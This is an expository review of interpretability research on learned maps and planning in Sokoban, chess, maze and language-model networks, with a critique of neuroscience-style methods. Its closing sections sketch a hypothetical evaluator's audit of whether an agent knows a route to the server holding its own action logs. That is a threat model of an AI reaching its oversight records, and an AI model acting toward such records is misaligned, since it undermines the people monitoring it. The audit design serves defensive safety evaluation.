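The edit specified only the first move of the long route, so the agent had to complete the rest itself, which it could not have done by following a fixed sequence of moves. However, the network might have treated the "never" squares as walls, in which case a habit for handling blocked corridors could have produced the same detour.

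Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on difficult levels from a standard set. Their probe for boxes predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps ahead. When they edited the planned direction of a push, the agent made the new push 49.3 percent of the time on average, and in 82.5 percent of cases at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Most failures seemed to involve pushes that would obviously have ruined the level. Edits to the agent's own path worked only 7.1 percent of the time on average. This suggests that the network mainly plans where the boxes should go and works out its own steps from that.

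### What extra time changes

Extra time to compute before moving should help a network more if it plans than if it acts from habit. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network process the first view of a level for six extra steps before moving, its success rate rose by 4.7 percent. During those steps, the decoded plan became longer and more accurate. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

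The network also gained time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its decoded plan improved about 60 percent faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60 percent or more of the levels. So the circles seem to be useful mainly because they give the network more time to compute.

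Bush and colleagues found that this benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the decodable plans. This timing fits the planning account, though many abilities improve together as a network trains.

The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares several complete plans by their value. It reported this with low confidence, since the network might compare plans using a measure of value that the probes missed.

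### The circuit behind the plan

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the network's weights and found that the plan could be read without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them carry planned paths. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there.

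The researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current view. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 percent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network builds a path in four stages:

1. **Start.** It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
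2. **Extend.** The weights between channels copy a mark one square onward in its own direction. One set of weights works forward from the boxes and another works backward from the targets. Weaker weights allow turns.
3. **Prune.** Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path until they erase the dead end.
4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

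The second stage contains a small model of the game, since the weights encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. This stage also explains why the network tends to choose short routes. Suppose paths grow by one square from each end on every pass. A route of six squares then joins up after three passes and a route of ten after five, so the network can choose the shorter one before the longer one is complete, without measuring either length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

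In one level with two equally good routes, the network's channels represented both until one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network therefore holds competing plans at once, at least briefly, which the 2024 probes had missed. Whether to call this search depends on whether a path's strength counts as an estimate of its value. The strength is at best a rough estimate, because it ignores the penalty for each step.

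Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to predict that stronger extension weights would help the network plan on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying these weights by 1.4 kept longer paths stable and let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The same kinds of weights appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

This is the best-understood case of learned planning in a network of this complexity. The network had to learn to plan, but it didn't have to discover the map, because its designers had already given it a grid of activations that matched the board, with the same weights applied to every square.

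### Later moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally pairs its network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and one activation per square, and it processes a position once before giving each legal move a probability.

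"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies Leela Chess Zero on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activation for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made small changes to each position that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential square with no special role in the puzzle cut the log odds by 0.55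 on average.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in an untrained copy of the network.

These results show that Leela's first move depends on information about its own next move. They are less conclusive about whether it works through the moves in order. A strong player may recognise h4 as the key square from the arrangement of the pieces, without calculating, and a network could learn such patterns too. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is odd if Leela simulates play. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

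Other attention heads follow the legal moves of particular pieces, which makes the look-ahead account more plausible. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers stopped only the heads for the piece that would make that move from carrying information out of the move's square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

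*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects weakened with distance and varied greatly with the type of puzzle, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit. The head described above mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the next move went to a different square. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, corrupting the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one option.

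### A correct plan that the network doesn't follow

Finding a plan inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same rules.

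The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the puzzles it failed. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and the same attention head still mattered. The correct move was usually forcing and involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had failed. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led it to solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved. The late preference for safety seems to cause many of the failures, though the researchers didn't trace how the network computes that preference.

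Anyone who had read only the look-ahead circuit would have predicted the sacrifice in these positions, and would have been wrong.

### Moving the goal in a maze

In some networks, researchers can find a representation of the goal without finding one of a route to it. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. By changing the activations in these channels, they could partly control where the network went without changing the maze.

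This experiment shows that the network uses an internal code for the goal's location and can combine a new goal with the walls of the maze. It doesn't show that the network represents the steps in between, because a network with a habit such as "when the cheese is to the left, take the left branch" would respond to the same edit. The goal also needs its own test, because reaching the cheese and reaching the corner required nearly the same moves in training.

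### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but a rhyme is easier to reach if the rest of the line leads up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic split the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into sparse features and traced how those features produced the second line of a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

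Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes, or the method may have missed some plans.

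*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to produce a particular later word, from backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow.

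The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" reliably. Suppressing the features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors. These features had much less effect when the researchers froze the features that prepare for "a" or "an", so they act partly through those features.

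The results were weaker for couplets. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that the rhyme influenced the rest of the line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at a single token before the second line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line about a bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

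To check whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, researchers removed the first line and the last word, then had the model fill in that word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

The change of rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. A model that improvises still has to use the first line to choose a rhyme at the end of the second, and the edit may only have changed the information it uses then. The changes to the earlier words are better evidence, but words ending in "-ight" include "light" and "night", so the averaged difference may also contain some of their meaning. That could push the line towards a bright or dark scene, making "light" or "night" a natural ending even without a planned rhyme.

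*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for a specialised signal at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear signal. This doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, because a small model could store the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line without computing anything special at the break.

The evidence for planning is therefore good in Claude 3.5 Haiku and for short-range choices such as "an", but less settled for rhymes in small open models. Even the "rabbit" plan consists mostly of the line's last word. The experiments didn't find the intermediate words represented in order, as pushes are in networks that play Sokoban.

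### A language model in a grid world

Researchers studying goal-directed behaviour tested a language model in a grid world, a setting closer to Sokoban. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, text drawings of grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model saw the whole grid and had to reach a goal one move at a time. The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at a few tokens just before or after its written reasoning.

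The reconstructed map was coarse. A nonlinear probe classified about 70 percent of cells correctly, and a linear one about 39 percent. Depending on the grid, the map showed the agent in its true cell 72 to 100 percent of the time and the goal in its true cell 83 to 99 percent of the time. But it also showed them in other cells nearby, so its precision was much lower. The map was even less accurate for walls.

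Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent would have been right on the reconstructed one. This share reached up to 88 percent in small and medium grids with few walls. The researchers concluded that many apparent failures came from a mistaken map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four possible moves are optimal. If the reconstructed map were unrelated to the model's beliefs, it would justify nearly half of all mistakes by chance. A map that marks several possible goal cells might justify more. Comparing the result with results from maps containing random errors of the same size would show how much the model's own map explains. The researchers also describe their evidence as largely correlational, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map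 the probe recovers.

Another probe was tested on predicting the next ten moves. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 40 percent of the time and the next four in a row 13 percent of the time. After the reasoning, it did so 54 percent and 9 percent of the time. Random guessing would get four moves in a row right 0.4 percent of the time, but routes through open space often continue in one direction, so information about the general heading could explain part of the probe's advantage over chance.

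The map's accuracy also fell during reasoning, from 75 to 60 percent. Once the model has written down its next move, it may no longer need the map. Its plan may then be in the text as much as in its activations.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues gave the lobby test and similar problems to eight language models, including GPT-4. The models did well on some simple layouts, but on other problems they invented connections or gave routes that looped. The researchers concluded that the results did not support an emergent ability to plan, possibly because the models did not understand the layouts. Those models are now outdated, but such failures are still hard to interpret.

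*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, a 2026 study, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on mazes. With written reasoning, Gemini solved 80 to 86 percent of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16 to 34 percent when the prompt drew the same kinds of maze as a grid. The study concluded that these models lack robust spatial world models.

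The drop shows that performance depends on the format, but it has at least two possible explanations. A model may have trouble working out which cells are connected from rows of characters, even if it could build and use a good map once it had the connections. The high score also doesn't require a spatial map, because a model can solve a maze from a list of connections by following links in its written reasoning.

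In another grid-world experiment, language models navigated best when the prompt gave coordinates, but some units in Llama-3.1-8B tracked the agent's position regardless of the format. Differences in performance between formats could therefore be misleading evidence about whether a model tracks position, although these correlations don't show that the model used those units.

Leela's failed puzzles are a clearer example, because the network computed the right continuation but played something else. A wrong answer can therefore come from a missing map, trouble reading the input, or a later step that overrides a good plan. Newer models that read text grids better would score higher on mazes even if they planned the same way, so higher scores alone would not show that they had acquired a map.

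## What neuroscience methods add to the search for world models and plans

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has a map, so researchers have to look inside it with methods that would find a map if there were one. Neuroscience methods help because they describe how a network arranges many items at once, which most interpretability tools don't. They reveal much less about how the network uses this arrangement, so researchers can best use them to decide what to edit in the network.

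### What the methods have found in language models

RSA has produced the most results. David and Fomin used it to show that a model can rearrange the weekdays to match an order stated in the prompt. They also described trees of meaningless tokens to Gemma-31B and scored how well the distances between activations matched differences in depth. The score was 0.92 for a tree of depth two and 0.73 for one of depth four. Yet parents and their children had the activations furthest apart, so the 0.92 does not mean that the model placed linked items close together.

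RSA can also compare a model's answers with its activations. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight models, using 5,000 nouns. Similarities inferred from forced choices between words matched the activations much better than those inferred from free association. So an evaluator who can't see a model's activations could still learn something about their geometry.

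Topological methods have been less productive. David and Fomin found a clear loop when the prompt arranged the weekdays in a cycle and none when it arranged them in a tree. Two other methods, in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) and *TIPS* (2026), detect only separate pieces and loops in a model's activations, so they could not identify a torus, which also has a cavity. Even counting pieces, loops and cavities is not enough, because a sphere with two circles attached has the same numbers of each as a torus, as *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) points out. Telling them apart requires a further calculation of how the two loops combine.

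*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) used tuning curves to look for units resembling place cells. Llama-3.1-8B had to move towards a goal on a five-by-five grid, which the prompt described in one of six formats. Within a single format, hundreds or thousands of units per layer correlated with particular positions on the grid, but no unit tracked the same position in all six. Simpler variables did carry over, with 448 units tracking the agent's horizontal position in all six formats, 258 its vertical position and 373 whether it was at the border.

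Another 286 units predicted in every format whether the model's move was correct, compared with 12 in a shuffled control. Silencing them reduced success only from 59 to 55 percent. Martorell also tried a looser criterion, selecting every unit that predicted correct moves in one format. This selected 59.7 percent of all units, and silencing them left the model unable to give coherent answers.

The abstraction measures were more selective. In the reversal task, Zeng and Wang found that the code for word identity generalised almost perfectly whether or not a model made the inference, while the code for context generalised better when the model made it.

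None of these methods has yet found a plan. The evidence of planning in Sokoban and chess networks came from probes and edits.

### No hexagonal grid code so far

There appears to be no published report of a hexagonal grid code in a large language model. The nearest results come from other kinds of network:

- Whittington, Warren and Behrens, in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, found grid-like and band-like units in the modified transformer they trained on spatial tasks.
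- *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes hexagonal units in a recurrent network that has to squeeze its activation through a narrow layer.
- Li and colleagues reported grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks on non-spatial tasks, but those weren't language models either.

The absence of a grid isn't very informative, because nobody seems to have looked under conditions where one could show up. Martorell's world had 25 cells, too few for a hexagonal lattice to repeat several times. A fair search would need long walks through a much larger world and the noise controls that neuroscientists use for grid scores.

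A search for a grid code would also have to look beyond single units, because the code could be spread over directions that no single unit follows. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit in one model to its best counterpart in another. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell only to 0.25 when they randomly rotated the activations, which mixes the units together but preserves every distance. Individual units therefore carry only slightly more meaning than arbitrary directions do.

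Even if a careful search finds no grid-like units, a network may still have a map, because most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained tracked position without such units.

### Compared with probes, sparse features and patching

| Method | Must researchers guess the variables? | Are relations among items visible? | Does it show use? | Cost at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | The items, and usually the relation | Yes, for every pair | No | Low |
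| Persistent homology | The items only | Only the overall shape | No | Rises steeply with the number of points |
| Tuning curves | Yes | No | No | Low, but with many false positives |
| Abstraction measures | Yes | Only whether a code carries over between items | No | Low for a few variables |
| Probes | Yes | Only through the chosen variable | No | Low |
| Sparse autoencoders | No, but someone has to interpret the features | Rarely, without further analysis | Only if researchers edit the features | High to train, then reusable |
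| Activation patching | Yes, to choose the inputs | Not directly | Yes | A separate run for each site and pair of inputs |

RSA's main advantage is in the third column. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear decoder shows one projection of the geometry, while the full table of distances captures what any linear projection could reveal, if the noise is equal in all directions. For 1,000 items, there are 499,500 distances, which a computer can calculate quickly. Researchers lose much of this advantage if they report only one template's score.

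Persistent homology is harder to scale. A thousand points can form up to 166 million triangles, and a search for cavities may also need some of the 41 billion possible tetrahedra. Software can skip many of them, but the remaining computation may be one reason studies of language models look for loops but not cavities.

Patching is the only method in the table that directly tests whether a model uses a representation, and it works well in combination with the others. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes could partly decode spatial variables from the middle layers, with an R² of up to 0.40, and patching those layers moved the model's answers towards a different path. Probe accuracy dropped sharply in the final layers, so probing only those layers would have missed most of the spatial information.

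Finding a complete circuit with the usual interpretability tools is also difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that circuit discovery takes extensive manual work, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a circuit may capture only part of the computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a behaviour has a unique circuit explanation at all. Researchers can show that a component matters without establishing which algorithm it belongs to.

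### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, while it started three video games. They could record all 3,510 transistors and remove any of them.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some of the other 385 stopped just one game. A careless researcher might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", although it is part of something general, such as an adder. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording showed had no direct role in setting it. A method related to PCA recovered the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Both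 are real variables, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip executes an instruction.

One reply is that a processor differs from a brain or a trained network, since its designers divided it into modules and a single broken transistor can stop the whole machine. This weakens the comparison, but Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse.

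A better reply is that the experiment tested the methods without good tasks or hypotheses. Starting a game uses much of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording themselves say that they could have learned more from the lesions if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation, and that a deliberate search for an adder might succeed. Researchers can design such tasks for language models, as Qin and colleagues did when they changed the names in a family but kept the relations the same.

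The most useful lesson is to test a method on a known system first. Interpretability researchers now have several such systems, including the Othello and taxi networks, whose maps they have edited successfully. If a method misses those maps, its failure to find a map in another network shouldn't count as evidence that the network has none.

### Similar geometry, different mechanisms

Two networks can compute the same function with different geometry. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for simple linear networks. For example, suppose a network represents four items in a ring at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Multiplying the first coordinate by ten and dividing the weights that read it by ten leaves the output the same for every input. But the second and fourth items, which were on opposite sides of the ring, are now the closest pair. With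 straight-line distances, the RSA score for a ring falls from 1 to 0.

The opposite error is more dangerous for an audit because it produces false confidence. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that RSA has led to contradictory findings about how closely networks resemble primate vision. In *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they show that two systems can easily get a high RSA score even if they classify objects in different ways. Suppose one network recognises things by shape and another by background. If every animal in the test photographs stands on grass and every vehicle is on a road, both networks will group the animals together and the vehicles together.

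More data doesn't necessarily help tell networks apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated similarity judgements from one network at a time, then tried to identify which network had produced them. Even with millions of judgements, it picked the right network less than 80 percent of the time. The test fitted models flexibly to behaviour, so the 80 percent figure doesn't apply directly to RSA on activations, but the same check would be worth running there.

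RSA has a better record on coarser questions. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), RSA was among the most reliable measures for telling apart families of models and regions of the brain. Braun and colleagues found that the geometry of a network's representations is much more constrained when the network must tolerate noise in its weights. A match in geometry may therefore reflect a real shared constraint, although it doesn't identify the mechanism.

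### Features that a network uses but barely shows

The share of variance a feature explains is also a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network got both right on new inputs. Just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the network's activations and the hard one for about 5 percent. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and hardly any trace of the hard one.

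A small example shows what this can do to RSA. Four items have every combination of two yes-or-no features, and the features contribute 50 and 5 to the squared distance:

| The two items differ in | Squared distance | Rank among the six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard feature only | 5 | 1.5 |
| Easy feature only | 50 | 3.5 |
| Both | 55 | 5.5 |

A template for the easy feature scores 0.87, while one for the hard feature scores 0, even though a linear probe could decode the hard feature perfectly. With several examples of each combination of features, a researcher could recover the hard feature by comparing only items that match on the easy one, but they would need to know which feature to look for.

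The experiments, first reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), point to two causes. The first is that networks are biased towards what they learn first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The second is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions and makes networks trained on the same hard task look different from one another.

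Interventions are stronger evidence than measurements of variance, as Lampinen and colleagues agree. But researchers usually choose what to edit by using PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the hard feature. A strong edit can also overwhelm other mechanisms and make the edited feature look like the only one that matters. Still, the easy features in these networks did affect the output, so the analysis was incomplete but not wrong.

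In an extreme case, a system could compute on encrypted data without ever representing it in readable form. Such encryption exists but is too slow for many practical uses, and there's no evidence that ordinary training produces anything like it.

### What a network allows that a brain doesn't

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers with access to a model's weights can record every activation, run the same input again and change a single number. They can also retrain a network on altered data or, as Zeng and Wang did, train its geometry directly. They can therefore test whether a map arises from the data and whether the network depends on it.

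Complete recording isn't enough by itself, as the microprocessor example shows, and not every researcher has it. Zeng and Wang had only the answers from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could measure geometry only in open-weight models. Martorell lacked the memory and computing power to examine larger Llama models.

### Auditing an agent's map

Imagine that evaluators are testing an agent that maintains 20 machines in a simulated company network. It can log in from one machine to another only along certain links. One machine stores the logs of the agent's own actions. The evaluators want to know whether the agent has an internal map of the network and uses it to get around. They could proceed as follows:

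1. State the relation. Here it is the number of log-ins needed to get from one machine to another. The evaluators also write templates for rival explanations, such as the order in which the prompt lists the machines, similar names and similar jobs. If two templates are nearly the same, they redesign the network.
2. Choose the items. Twenty machines give 190 pairs. The evaluators use random names and reassign them across several layouts, so that a name doesn't reveal a location. They set some machines and links aside for later tests.
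3. Fix the baselines before seeing any results. These include shuffled names, an untrained copy of the model, a prompt that leaves out the links, and simulated activations that merely mix each machine with its neighbours. The evaluators also need a positive control, which is a network they have trained to use such a map and have checked by editing it.
4. Measure the geometry. They record activations at several layers just before the agent chooses a command, and compare the distances with every template. To keep an easier feature from hiding the map, they compare machines that do similar jobs.
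5. Intervene. They estimate a shift along the layout from some machines and apply it to others. The agent should then choose a log-in that would be valid from the new location. For comparison, they make equally large shifts along directions that distinguish the machines just as well but don't follow the layout.
6. Test new routes. They close one link, open another and ask for trips the agent has never made. Then they repeat the edits during those trips.

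The last step matters because a network can succeed on familiar routes without a map, as Baumgartner and colleagues found with the network they trained on shortest paths.

| Outcome | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The geometry matches, but edits have no effect | The activations contain a map-like layout. The agent may use another copy of the information, or may not use it at all. |
| The geometry doesn't match, but swapping whole activations changes the route | The agent uses a code for its location, possibly with a list of links. |
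| The geometry matches and edits work, but new routes fail | The agent uses a map in familiar conditions. It may lack some links or lose track of its position. |
| The geometry matches, edits work and new routes succeed | The agent uses a map in networks like those tested. It may have other methods too. |
| Nothing turns up, but the positive control passes | The agent probably doesn't code this relation in this form at these layers. |
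| Nothing turns up, and the positive control fails | The audit gives no information about the agent's map. |

### What a safety evaluator could conclude

If every step gives a good result, an evaluator could say that the agent knows how to reach the log server and uses that knowledge to choose its moves. This could be worth knowing if the agent's job never requires it to go there. The evaluator could repeat the audit after further training to see whether the map had changed.

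The evaluator could not say that the agent intends to go to the log server, because an agent can know a route without planning to take it. The chess network Leela shows that even a plan in the activations may not determine the move. The evaluator also could not conclude from a negative result that the agent is safe, because the audit covers only one relation, in one format, at the chosen layers.

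Unfamiliar concepts are even harder to find, because templates and probes can detect only what the researcher thought to look for. The Sudoku network seemed to represent the board imperfectly until researchers probed for what the rules required. If a model has concepts that people lack, evaluators may never think of the better probe.

PCA, persistent homology and sparse autoencoders can reveal that some structure exists, but not what it means. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that OpenAI text embeddings of colours and dates both lie roughly around loops. Without labels, we couldn't tell from the shape which loop represented colours and which represented dates. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the modest but significant match between the geometry of colour words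 in language models and a standard colour space. Philosophers disagree about when such a match amounts to representing colour.

Evaluators could group situations by the agent's behaviour, collecting those in which it acts alike for no obvious reason, then look for what the activations share and edit it. They could also compare models. In *From Associations to Activations*, the similarities measured within other models explained a large share of each model's geometry, so the unexplained part may be a good place to look for concepts peculiar to one model. People may not understand what either approach finds.

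### From small models to large ones

Small models are good for testing methods, but their results don't transfer reliably to larger ones. In David and Fomin's study, small models could form a rough map, but only the larger models used it cleanly. The relational reasoning that Qin and colleagues studied also depended on model size. Among Zeng and Wang's 11 models, the share of sessions with inference correlated at 0.83 with the logarithm of model size.

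We can infer almost nothing about a large model from the absence of a map in a small one. A map that a small model does use is a good reason to look for the same mechanism in larger related models, but a larger model may have replaced it or added another. Geometry that comes from the statistics of text, such as the circular arrangement of the months, is probably the safest to extrapolate, since it appears in simple word embeddings as well as in Gemma. Whether a model uses that geometry has to be tested separately for each one. Zeng and Wang examined activations only in models with at most 72 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems now in use.
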